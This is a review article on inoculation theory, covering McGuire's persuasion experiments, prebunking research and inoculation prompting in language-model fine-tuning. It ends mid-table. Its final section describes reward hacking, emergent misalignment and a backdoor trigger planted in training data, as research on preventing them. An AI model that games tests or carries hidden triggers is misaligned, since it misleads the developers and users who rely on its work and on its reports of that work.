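# Inoculation theory: from McGuire's attitude research to prebunking and inoculation prompting

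## How McGuire made beliefs resistant to persuasion

Inoculation theory is a theory in social psychology about how people resist persuasion. William McGuire, then a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed it around 1960. Most research on persuasion at the time dealt with what makes a message convincing, but McGuire wanted to know how to prepare people to keep a belief when they meet a convincing message against it. He based his approach on vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, which provokes the body's defences without causing the disease, and the body then copes better with the full-strength virus. McGuire thought that a person who has met weakened arguments against a belief should likewise give up less of it under a strong attack. Psychologists later used the word "inoculation" for prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation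 technique, and explaining it, before they meet it. Since 2025, AI researchers have also used the word for inoculation prompting, a way of training language models in which the training prompts request an unwanted behaviour so that the model does not show it afterwards.

The idea had a wartime precursor. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a master's thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments, recounts that the US Army engaged psychologists to find out how to stop soldiers expecting an early end to the Second World War. The psychologists compared one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which also addressed the opposing arguments. In 1953 one of them, Lumsdaine, showed with Janis that two-sided messages also left people more resistant to later propaganda. Because these messages both supported a position and addressed the arguments against it, the result did not show which part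 produced the resistance. McGuire separated the two parts into supportive defences, which give only arguments for a belief, and refutational defences, which state arguments against the belief and refute them.

### The mechanism

McGuire started from selective exposure, people's tendency to protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who does this successfully ends up very sure of the belief but unable to defend it, because they have had no practice and have no arguments ready. The extreme case is a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have never had to defend it, such as "brush your teeth after every meal". McGuire chose truisms for the experiments because they came closest to the medical case of a body raised in a germ-free environment.

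On this account, giving such a person more reasons for the belief does little, because they think the reasons belabour the obvious and hardly attend to them. Presenting an attack on the belief and then refuting it works in two ways. The mere mention of counterarguments reveals that the belief is open to attack, a realisation that later researchers call threat, and this motivates the person to look for support. The refutation answers those particular counterarguments and makes them less plausible. The attack has to be the right strength, and in a companion paper McGuire described a weakened one that "stimulates—without overcoming" the person's defences.

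Ready-made answers should help only against the arguments they answer, whereas motivation to strengthen the belief should also help against arguments the person has never seen. Protection against new arguments is the theory's distinctive prediction, since no theory of inoculation is needed to explain why people find an argument less convincing just after reading a rebuttal of it.

### The 1961 experiment

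McGuire's 1961 paper *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* tests the two kinds of defence separately and together, against old and new arguments. It also tests them when given before and after an attack.

The 168 participants, psychology students at Illinois, believed they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. Each read a series of messages of about 600 words, had five minutes for each, and underlined the crucial clause in every paragraph. This task disguised the study's purpose and made them read closely. The messages concerned four health truisms: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, that penicillin has been almost entirely beneficial, that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor once a year. At the end of the two-hour session,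 the students rated their own agreement with four statements about each truism on a 15-point scale.

Each message opened with a paragraph naming two arguments, then gave each argument its own paragraph. One refutational defence of yearly medical check-ups answered the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. Another answered the objections that they would breed hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor until the next appointment. Each attack presented one of these pairs at full strength, supported by purported facts. McGuire could therefore attack a student's belief with either the arguments the student had seen refuted or the other pair.

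Belief averaged 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence, a loss of 2.50 points. When participants read a refutation before an attack that used the same arguments, belief averaged 12.16, so the refutation prevented (12.16 − 9.94) / 2.50, or 89%, of that loss.

| Defence | Arguments in the attack | Belief, defence before attack | Belief, defence after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
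| Refutation alone | Same as refuted | 12.16 (89% of loss prevented) | 12.31 (95%) |
| Refutation alone | New | 9.96 (1%) | 9.62 (none) |
| Support alone | New | 10.54 (24%) | 10.42 (19%) |
| Refutation and support | Same as refuted | 11.51 (63%) | 12.19 (90%) |
| Refutation and support | New | 11.25 (52%) | 11.66 (69%) |

Refutation gave nearly complete protection against the arguments it had dealt with and practically none against others. Support alone did a little better against new arguments, but neither defence alone was reliably different from no defence, so the 24% may be due to chance. When the defence came first, refutation alone prevented a loss of 0.02 points against new arguments and support alone 0.60, while the two together prevented 1.31, about twice the sum. McGuire thought the refutation had shaken the students enough to make them take the supporting arguments seriously.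 The results fit this explanation, but students given both defences had also read twice as much in favour of the belief as students given one.

How strongly people held a belief just after reading a defence of it poorly predicted how well they would resist an attack. Among students who read a defence but no attack, those who read only supporting arguments scored highest, at 13.48, and those who read only refutations scored lowest, at 11.30. Vinson notes that McGuire later called this the "paper tiger" effect, in which supporting arguments make a belief look stronger but leave it about as vulnerable to attack.

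McGuire had expected defences to work better after the attack than before it, reasoning that an attack is the best proof that a belief is vulnerable. They worked about equally well. Double defences did slightly better after the attack (11.93 against 11.40), but the difference could easily be chance (p = .13). McGuire suspected that order could hardly matter when everything happened within one session. The result is still a problem for the vaccine analogy, because if a rebuttal works as well after an attack as before it, the 89% can be explained without assuming that people built up defences in advance.

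### New arguments and the need for time

The main problem was that refutation failed to protect beliefs against new arguments, although it had given substantial protection against them in two of McGuire's earlier studies. McGuire attributed the difference to the interval between defence and attack, which had been a week in one earlier study and two days in the other. In the new experiment, the attack followed immediately. He argued that a person who has never defended a truism needs time to find reasons for it, so protection against new arguments should first grow and then fade as the motivation to find reasons wears off. The double defence works immediately because the supporting message supplies those reasons.

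Vinson gives figures for the study with the one-week interval. Belief stood at 13.23 without an attack and at 5.73 after an attack with no prior defence. Students who had read refutations of arguments other than those in the attack ended at 8.70, so this defence prevented about 40% of the loss. Its effect did not differ reliably from that of refuting the same arguments. In the *Sociometry* experiment, where the attack came without delay, refuting different arguments prevented only 1% of the loss. The contrast appears to give strong support to the delay hypothesis, but a later experiment by McGuire makes that support less clear. Its attack also came without delay, yet refuting different arguments prevented about 30% of the loss, although the attack was so weak that this protection was not statistically significant. Each of these experiments used a single interval, so the case for delay rests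 on comparing experiments whose attacks differed greatly in strength.

In the one-week study, refutations did protect beliefs against new arguments, and McGuire also looked for the reason. Students rated the credibility of the attacking arguments, and both kinds of refutation lowered the rating, from about 54 out of 70 to the mid-forties. Hearing that objections to a belief tend to have answers seems to make the next objection less credible. There was much weaker evidence for McGuire's preferred explanation, that students had gone looking for support for their beliefs. Those who had read refutations produced somewhat more arguments of their own, but the difference was not statistically significant (p < .20). The judges who found these arguments slightly better were high-school teachers with no training in judging arguments.

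### The replication and the meta-analysis

Inoculation theory began with an experiment that McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961, and nobody directly repeated it for sixty years. The experiment compared refutational defences with supportive ones. Two days after the defence, students' beliefs were attacked with the same arguments that the refutations had covered. According to Vinson, an attack with no prior defence cut belief from 12.62 to 6.64. Belief ended at 7.39 among students given a supportive defence and a little above 10 among those given a refutational one, so refutation prevented roughly 60% of the loss and support about an eighth.

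Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment as a registered report, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed beforehand. They could do this because McGuire had deposited the original messages with a documentation service. They recruited students at three Dutch universities and ran the study online with two truisms: McGuire's claim about penicillin, now worded for antibiotics, and a modern one, that investing in education is very important. Students read refutations, supporting arguments or nothing, and rated their belief. Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack and rated their belief again. Of the 1,331 who began, 679 remained for the analysis, about 300 fewer than planned. The researchers had excluded repeat participants, dropouts and 188 people whose initial belief rating was below 10.

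Belief fell by 1.40 points after inoculation, 2.40 after support and 2.22 with no treatment, so the original pattern held, with inoculation protecting belief best. But part of this advantage reflects where the groups started. Straight after reading, inoculated students scored 12.91 and supported students 13.38, so nearly half of the one-point difference in their losses existed before the attack. After the attack, the inoculated group scored 11.51, the supported group 10.97 and the untreated group 10.91. A gap of about 0.6 points on a 15-point scale is a modest effect for an essay of 700 to 800 words on the exact belief under attack.

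The result also differed by topic. For education, belief fell by 1.74 points after inoculation and by 3.04 without treatment. For antibiotics, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that was not significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the sixty-year-old texts may have lost credibility, and that students may have found it hard to say what they thought about antibiotics without having read anything. Another, simpler explanation may be that inoculation had little to prevent, since the attack on antibiotics lowered untreated students' belief less than half as much as the attack on education did.

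A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which statistically pooled 54 cases from earlier studies, found effects of similar size. It measured them in Cohen's *f*, which for two equal groups is half the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. As Fransen and colleagues report the results, inoculation exceeded no treatment by *f* = .21 and supportive messages by *f* = .11. The replication's figures were .21 and .26. Only about half of the pooled studies had compared inoculation with supportive messages, and the meta-analysis included none of McGuire's studies because he had reported too few statistics.

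Banas and Rains found less support for the details of the theory. Refuting different arguments from those in the later attack protected beliefs as well as refuting the same ones, which supports the theory's most important claim, that protection extends to arguments people haven't seen refuted. McGuire had predicted that protection would rise with time and then fall, but it was about equal for immediate attacks and moderate delays, and declined after roughly two weeks. Later researchers mostly studied beliefs that people had already heard disputed, and someone who has argued about a subject before may not need days to find a reply. This conjecture would reconcile the pooled result with McGuire's failure to protect truisms against new arguments immediately after treatment.

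Studies in which participants felt more threat also did not show significantly more resistance. This is a serious gap because threat is supposed to drive the whole process. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, describes scholars reconsidering both what threat is and how much it matters. Compton and Ivanov (2012), in *Untangling threat during inoculation theory–conferred resistance*, found that an explicit warning of a coming attack may produce most of the threat, more than the counterarguments and refutations do. *Inoculation theory revisited* (2025), a theoretical paper, recounts a 2001 experiment by Michael Pfau and colleagues in which messages written to make people angry raised more threat than messages written to make them happy. The happy messages still produced the greatest resistance, so people can evidently become harder to persuade without feeling very threatened.

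### Contested beliefs

McGuire doubted that the findings would apply to beliefs people know are disputed. Someone who holds a controversial view already knows that others attack it, so they should welcome supporting arguments and be ready to use them. They might even avoid a refutational message because it brings up formidable objections. McGuire therefore expected supporting arguments alone to work better for disputed beliefs than for truisms, and expected adding a refutation to help disputed beliefs less.

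Szybillo and Heslin (1973) tested supportive and refutational defences on a controversial issue in marketing and found that all of them gave some resistance. Refutation still worked better than support, as McGuire had found with truisms. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, had people discuss a contested belief in groups. They hypothesised that only those who had to defend the belief would gain resistance, and reported results that supported this. Researchers have since applied the method to politics, health and commerce, where hardly any beliefs are truisms.

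Even McGuire's truisms no longer qualified as truisms when Fransen and colleagues tested them on 56 students before the replication. None of the beliefs reached an average of 13 out of 15, their threshold for a truism, and the averages ranged from 6.25 to 11.73. Such differences in initial agreement also make beliefs harder to study. Many later experimenters measured attitudes only once, after the attack, so a higher score can mean either that the message protected the belief or that it had changed people's minds before the attack.

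## Prebunking against misinformation, including misinformation made with AI

Someone has to write each of McGuire's refutational defences for a particular belief, and they work most reliably when the writer has guessed which arguments people will meet, which is hard to do on social media. In the late 2010s the Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek and their colleagues moved from defending single beliefs to teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as blaming one group for a complicated problem or pretending that only two options exist. The same technique turns up in many messages, so they hoped that one lesson would act as a "broad-spectrum vaccine". Their article *Prebunking on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (Social Science Space, 2022) explains that this approach avoids heated arguments about which news sources to believe and doesn't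 require predicting which falsehood will go viral next. In McGuire's terms, the approach depended on protecting people against arguments they had never seen refuted, where his own results were least consistent.

### How a video or a game teaches a technique

A typical video lasts less than two minutes and covers one technique. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) describe five such videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. Each video first warns that misinformation is coming, then explains the technique and what is wrong with it, and ends with a weakened example, which the researchers call a "microdose". The example for false dichotomies is the Star Wars line "Only a Sith deals in absolutes", according to the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*.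 The examples are fictional, funny and non-political to avoid putting supporters of any party on the defensive.

The free browser game Bad News gives players practice, which videos don't offer viewers. The player builds an online following by spreading fake news. In the round on emotional language, the player learns how fear and outrage attract attention, chooses between versions of a post, and gains followers by choosing a manipulative one. Go Viral!, a similar game, deals with misinformation about COVID-19.

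### The Instagram and EU studies

In February 2025, a 19-second ad warned 375,597 Instagram users in the UK, aged 18 to 34, about emotional manipulation and showed them an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, the researchers ran a one-question quiz in the same feed, asking whether another invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*). In the group shown the ad, 59.6% of the 403 respondents correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the 403 in the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap of about 21 percentage points had not narrowed.

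The gap probably overstates the ad's effect. The researchers drew the control group from users born in April, July or October, which is close to random assignment, but limited the treated group to people who had watched at least half the video, just 12% of the users the ad reached. Those people may be better at spotting manipulation anyway. Even if the video caused the whole difference, the average gain across everyone reached would be only about 2.6 points, assuming the other 88% learned nothing. Gains in the earlier YouTube trial of the 2022 videos were roughly 5 to 10%.

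Instagram limited the quiz to one question with two answers, so guessing would have given 50% correct. The control group scored below that, and the treated group only somewhat above it. Every respondent saw a manipulative headline, so nobody knows whether viewers would also have seen fearmongering in a fair one. Fewer than 1% of invited users answered, and those who answered after five months were probably different people from the earlier respondents. The researchers did not measure whether anyone believed or shared less misinformation. The only behaviour they recorded was clicking a link to learn more, which happened in 0.31% of ad displays in the treated group and 0.11% in the control group.

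Unlike the Instagram study, surveys in 12 EU countries used random assignment and neutral items. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three videos that Google had shown to more than 120 million YouTube users before the European elections of June 2024. One dealt with scapegoating, one with discrediting opponents through personal attacks, and one with decontextualization (removing information from its context). TIME reported that the decontextualization video opens with the words "We are all at risk of manipulation online right now."

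The 19,735 participants, all 45 or older, watched one of the 50-second videos or, in the control group, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Some participants in France, Germany and Italy watched 20-second versions instead. They all then judged 16 to 18 short statements, some manipulative and some neutral. One manipulative statement blamed failing local businesses on teenagers' online shopping addiction, and its neutral counterpart gave a figure for how common shopping addiction is. Participants rated how manipulative each statement was and how willing they were to share it. They also chose the technique from a list that included "None of the above".

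The 50-second videos slightly widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral items, by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. Only one of the 20-second versions had a reliable effect of this kind. When people had to name the technique, the effects were larger, but all six videos also made people more likely to see a technique in neutral items:

| Video | Length | Change in correct answers, manipulative items (standard deviations) | Change in correct answers, neutral items (standard deviations) |
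|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 50 s | +0.36 | −0.20 |
| Scapegoating | 20 s | +0.21 | −0.19 |
| Decontextualization | 50 s | +0.32 | −0.19 |
| Decontextualization | 20 s | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| Discrediting | 50 s | +0.21 | −0.13 |
| Discrediting | 20 s | +0.10 | −0.09 |

For the longer videos the gain is clearly greater than the loss, while for the shorter ones the two nearly cancel out. Biddlestone and colleagues nevertheless report that all six videos improved "technique discernment", which they calculated as the percentage of correct answers on manipulative items minus the percentage on neutral ones. Someone who saw scapegoating in every item would score 100 and someone who made no mistakes would score 0, so the separate columns are a better guide. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from the answer list, which always included two techniques that the video had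 not taught, and they point out that the neutral items formed an unreliable scale. The videos did not raise ratings of how manipulative the neutral items were.

The results on sharing were also mixed. All six videos increased people's preference for sharing neutral items over manipulative ones, but mainly by making them more willing to share the neutral ones. Only the longer decontextualization video reduced willingness to share manipulative items, and only slightly (by 0.04 standard deviations), while the longer scapegoating video increased it. Participants stated these intentions minutes after watching a video, about items the researchers had written. The researchers didn't measure actual sharing or whether participants believed any particular false claim.

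### AI as a source, a writer and a presenter

Experiments on misinformation written by AI provide little evidence that general warnings work. For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had ChatGPT write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. American participants read an article and rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject. The articles influenced them about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human.

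In the first experiment, with 603 people, some read a warning before the misleading article that AI systems reproduce human biases and make things up. The warning lowered their trust in AI but did not reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", changed neither. In the second experiment, with 620 people, the article cited invented experts and statistics, and some read a longer warning that covered such fabrications. Trust fell again, but the drop in the article's influence was not statistically significant (0.25 standard deviations, p = .07). A 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence, by 0.36 standard deviations, but not significantly more than the warning did. Only people who received both the warning and the correction gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read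 the article.

Spearing and colleagues think the warned readers were suspicious but knew too little economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The warning was about a source, so the experiments don't show whether a lesson on a misinformation technique, such as citing fake experts, would have worked better. The experiments do show that people can trust AI less and still absorb the claims in an AI-written article.

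Language models can also write prebunks, and the evidence for this use is more encouraging. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) studied 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024, using five rumours about election fraud. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Breitbart article that promoted a rumour and official facts about election security, and asked it to write an article inoculating readers against the rumour. They revised the instructions until the result for one rumour satisfied experienced reviewers, then reused the instructions for the other rumours. According to Caltech, where Linegar did his doctorate, it took many attempts to get the model to weaken the false claims without repeating them verbatim.

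Participants read either the prebunk or an unrelated AI-written article about remote work, then the Breitbart article. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the prebunked group. This difference of about half a point shrank after a week but was still statistically reliable. The prebunk also reduced the loss of confidence in the national vote count by about 0.19 points, but this effect disappeared within a week. Effects varied between rumours. The article about voter rolls raised belief by one point without a prebunk and by 0.05 points with one. The prebunk against a rumour about late-counted votes had no effect, perhaps because the article promoting it persuaded nobody.

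Linegar and colleagues found no evidence that human-assisted prebunks worked better than purely AI-written ones. That comparison is weak because the two kinds of prebunk addressed different rumours, and the experiment included no prebunk written entirely by people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write an effective prebunk, but not that it can write one as well as an expert. There is less evidence outside elections. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that few trials have tested AI-written inoculation messages about health.

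*Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (August 2026), from PERIL, an extremism research lab at American University, compares an AI avatar with a human presenter. The study randomly assigned 2,394 US adults to watch nothing or a short video about the manufactured doubt behind Holocaust denial. Viewers liked and trusted the avatar, which was labelled "AI Generated", less than the human, but learned to recognise the technique equally well from both. The effect of the 20-second AI video faded more over time than that of the 45-second one. PERIL's summary gives no separate scores for the two presenters, so it is unclear how large a difference the study could have missed.

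### Better judgement or more suspicion

The most serious objection to prebunking is that it may simply make people call more things false. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two quantities. Discrimination is how well people tell true items from false ones, and response bias is how ready they are to call any item false. The usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of false items called false) − z(share of true items called false),

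where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero.

Suppose that before training, people correctly call 70% of false items false and mistakenly call 30% of true items false. Their d′ is 1.05. If training raises these figures to 80% and 40%, people catch more falsehoods, but d′ rises only to 1.09 because they have mostly become more suspicious. If training instead raises only the first figure to 80%, d′ rises to 1.37. An experimenter who tested only false items would see the same improvement in both cases.

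Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of the games Bad News and Go Viral!. Participants had rated items on a scale, so the researchers could compare correct and mistaken "true" judgements at every cut-off between true and false. This method needs fewer assumptions than d′. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, and players rated everything as less true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could do more harm than good, since someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may be worse off than someone who believes that 5G towers cause COVID-19.

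Other experiments on Bad News had similar results. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports more suspicion and little if any gain in discrimination, and *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) reports no gain with Indian headlines. The largest dataset among the earlier results listed in the 2025 paper came from more than 14,000 people who played the game online. Their discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations, but their tendency to call items false rose by 0.40, and there was no control group.

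Supporters of prebunking have replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Van der Linden is a co-author, so an independent check would be useful, but the analysis has a much larger sample than the critics' and covers videos as well as games.

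The larger analysis makes it unlikely that prebunking in general only makes people more suspicious. It leaves open whether Bad News does, since separate experiments on it keep finding no improvement. Results also differ between videos. *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics* describes one study of 1,583 people in which all three videos tested helped people detect manipulative content, but only the one on polarisation reliably improved their ability to tell it from other content. Spotting manipulation also differs from judging truth, since a manipulative headline can be accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gordon Pennycook and others. According to its title, inoculation and prompts to think about accuracy improved accuracy judgements together "but not alone".

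### Fading, boosters and later correction

Few studies follow people for long. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies, most of which measured effects immediately. PERIL tested its participants three times. Straight after the video, 72% of viewers recognised the technique in an unrelated post, compared with 43% of people who had watched nothing. After two weeks the figures were 72% and 58%, and after four and a half weeks 75% and 63%. The viewers' lead shrank from 29 points to 12 because the comparison group improved, perhaps from taking the test repeatedly.

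Researchers have tried to prolong the effect with booster sessions, which repeat or refresh the lesson. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that boosters aimed at memory increased long-term resistance, and their work suggests that effects fade mainly because people forget. That may be why short lessons on one technique last longer than broader ones, which is how van der Linden and colleagues explain their five-month result. In PERIL, 57% of viewers could no longer recall the video after four and a half weeks, yet they still did better than people who had never seen one. This complicates the account a little, though perhaps these viewers remembered the lesson but not where they learned it.

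The alternative to prebunking is debunking, which means correcting a claim after people have met it. People often keep relying on a claim even after a clear correction, but the person writing the correction knows exactly what to refute. Spearing and colleagues conclude from earlier research that prebunking and debunking work about equally well, and their own experiment suggests using both where possible.

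### Whether technique training is still inoculation

Fransen and colleagues, who replicated McGuire's first experiment, doubt that technique training works by the process he proposed. McGuire's treatment always concerned the topic of the later attack, and was supposed to make people think of arguments for a belief they already held. A video about scapegoating doesn't defend a particular belief. It helps people recognise manipulative messages, but Fransen and colleagues point out that people may recognise a message as manipulative and still be influenced by it.

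Van der Linden and colleagues answer part of this objection. They say that in laboratory studies, people who identify a technique also tend to rate misleading posts as less reliable. But they accept that identification is only a first step towards resistance. PERIL's video on collective blame, about holding all Jews responsible for what the Israeli government does, raised recognition of the technique from 66% to 87% but also made the claim itself seem slightly more credible. PERIL got the same result when it retested the video and when it slightly altered the script, and it left the video out of its public campaign.

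The AI-written election prebunks are closer to McGuire's method than the technique videos are. Each one refuted a specific rumour before people read a persuasive article supporting it, and Linegar and colleagues measured belief before and after. But many participants had no sound belief to protect. Republicans initially rated their belief in the rumours at about 7.3 out of 10 on average, and the prebunks worked for them too, so part of the effect must have come from something other than defending an existing belief.

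## Inoculation prompting: requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the text in the training examples more probable. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, each with a prompt and a response. Developers fine-tune models to teach them skills such as programming, but the examples used may also teach an unwanted trait.

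Suppose the examples are solutions to programming exercises that each include a test the program has to pass. One exercise asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and its test checks that the function returns 2 when given 10. A function that returns 2 for every number passes. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test or reward signal without doing the intended task. A model trained on many such solutions gets better at writing Python but also learns to game tests. The developer could write better tests or correct the solutions, but both can be expensive.

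### The procedure

Ordinary fine-tuning raises log p(y | x), the log probability the model assigns to response y given prompt x. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps y the same but adds an instruction to x that requests the unwanted trait. Training then raises log p(y | x′), where x′ is the modified prompt. After training, people use the model with ordinary prompts x.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on programming solutions like the one above, with an added instruction in the user's message. One such instruction began "Your code should only work on the provided test case". This made the bad solution what the user had requested, and the fine-tuned model gamed tests less often when not asked to. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, put the instruction in the system prompt, a standing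 instruction that comes before the user's messages.

### Why the model has less to learn

According to both papers, the method works because the prompt leaves training little to teach. In an invented example, a model's response either shows the trait or doesn't, and the model gives the trait a probability of 0.01 under the ordinary prompt x. If the training response shows the trait, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training reduces the loss by raising the trait's logit, the score from which the model computes the probability. The upward push on the logit is 1 − p, where p is the trait's probability, so here it is 0.99. If the instruction in x′ raises p to 0.95, the loss is only 0.05 nats and the push is 0.05, about a twentieth of what it was. The instruction doesn't make correct Python syntax more likely, so the loss on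 syntax stays the same and the model still learns it.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much an instruction accounts for a response as log p(y | x′) − log p(y | x), the change in the response's log-probability when the instruction is added to the prompt. Both probabilities come from the model before fine-tuning. In the example, the difference is about 4.55 nats, nearly all of the loss without the instruction.

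In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) checked whether real inoculation prompts lower the loss. Their training data consisted of malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as advice to "gaslight" people to make them more open-minded. The average loss per piece of text was 3.70 nats without an added prompt, 3.36 with prompts requesting evil answers and 3.83 with neutral prompts. The drop with the evil prompts is much smaller than in the invented example, presumably because most words in an answer are hard to predict even when its general tone is predictable. The result fits the explanation but does not prove that the lower loss protects the model.

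In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a rough formula. Let *T*\* be the level of a trait that training rewards, and *T*ₛ the level that the model shows before fine-tuning when its prompt includes the inoculation instruction. Fine-tuning with the instruction then changes the trait, as measured under ordinary prompts, by

*k*(*T*\* − *T*ₛ),

where *k* is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, the training examples score 90, and the instruction raises the model's score to 80. With *k* = 0.9, inoculated training adds 9 points and leaves the model at 19, whereas ordinary training would take it to 90. The formula assumes that training continues until the model fully matches the examples.

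It also predicts that an instruction that draws out the wanted trait along with the unwanted one should stop the model from learning either. Wichers and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits. When the responses were playful and brief, requesting brevity during training prevented nearly all the brevity and kept almost all the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, requesting playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic. Across 32 comparisons, *k* was close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes.

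### Separating traits that occur together

Tan and colleagues began with traits that are easy to measure. They rewrote correct solutions to school-level maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits, which persisted in conversations unrelated to maths. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead led to Spanish in normal type, although the fine-tuning data contained no examples of either combination.

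Inoculating against one trait sometimes suppressed the other too. GPT-4.1 inoculated against Spanish also used capitals less. In a repeat with the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, the version inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalised English in 35% of its answers under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and in 75% when the prompt also told it to be concise. The version inoculated against capitals wrote Spanish in normal type at least 96% of the time under both prompts.

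The method also worked when the two traits appeared in separate examples. A model fine-tuned on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the instruction about Spanish only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The more practical experiments concerned emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. A model that learns to write insecure code may express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that have this effect. Two covered insecure code and reward hacking, and the third was a new dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos". They added the same system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to all three. Misaligned answers became very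 rare on eight open-ended questions, with 100 answers to each.

Surprisingly, this prompt worked even for the unpopular tastes, which are not malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that even these examples serve as evidence of bad intent during fine-tuning, and that the prompt accounts for that intent in advance. The inoculated models kept the narrow habits, so the model trained on insecure code still wrote it. That suits a developer who wants the narrow behaviour without its wider effects, but one who wants secure code would need a different remedy.

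### Testing what the prompt contributes

Tan and colleagues tested whether any unusual sentence would work, as it might if the model simply learned to show the trait when that sentence was present. They compared two nearly identical system prompts on the insecure code data, both describing a model that writes code and is otherwise helpful and honest. Adding that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment, while a placebo adding only that users often ask for code did not. Grant and colleagues found much the same with the malicious answers, where random sentences left 97% of the trait in place and neutral instructions left 95%. They also found that the remaining trait depended partly on the wording of the system prompt, so the presence of a cue plays some role.

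Another experiment tested whether an inoculation prompt can rely on an association the model has only recently learned. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers alone. When the system prompt in this second stage was neutral, the model began to speak German as Bob too. When it was "You are Alice.", the model continued to speak Spanish as Bob, just as it did with an explicit instruction to speak German. The Alice prompt gave no protection when they skipped the first stage, which is strong evidence that the protection came from the learned association and not the words themselves. A version with capitals for Alice and Spanish for Bob gave less consistent results. Bob's name worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish, but Alice's worked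 less well than an instruction to use capitals.

Some other results fit this explanation less well. In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. Tan and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the lists. The share of answers in which GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the rise, but so did one about hating owls, so the prompt does not always have to request the trait. A prompt about loving birds failed. Tan and colleagues think the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" itself.

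The prompt can also describe when the trait appears. Tan and colleagues built a dataset with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, by placing a special string in the prompts of 6,000 insecure examples but not in those of 6,000 secure ones. They gave every example the same system prompt, which described an assistant that is evil only when "an unusual token" appears. This largely disabled the trigger, even though the prompt did not identify the string or the bad examples. A prompt that called the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

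### Four flawed datasets

Wichers and colleagues, whose group included researchers from Anthropic, concentrated on whether a model can still learn the wanted skill. They used four kinds of training data, each with a built-in flaw:

| Wanted skill | Unwanted trait | Model | One inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
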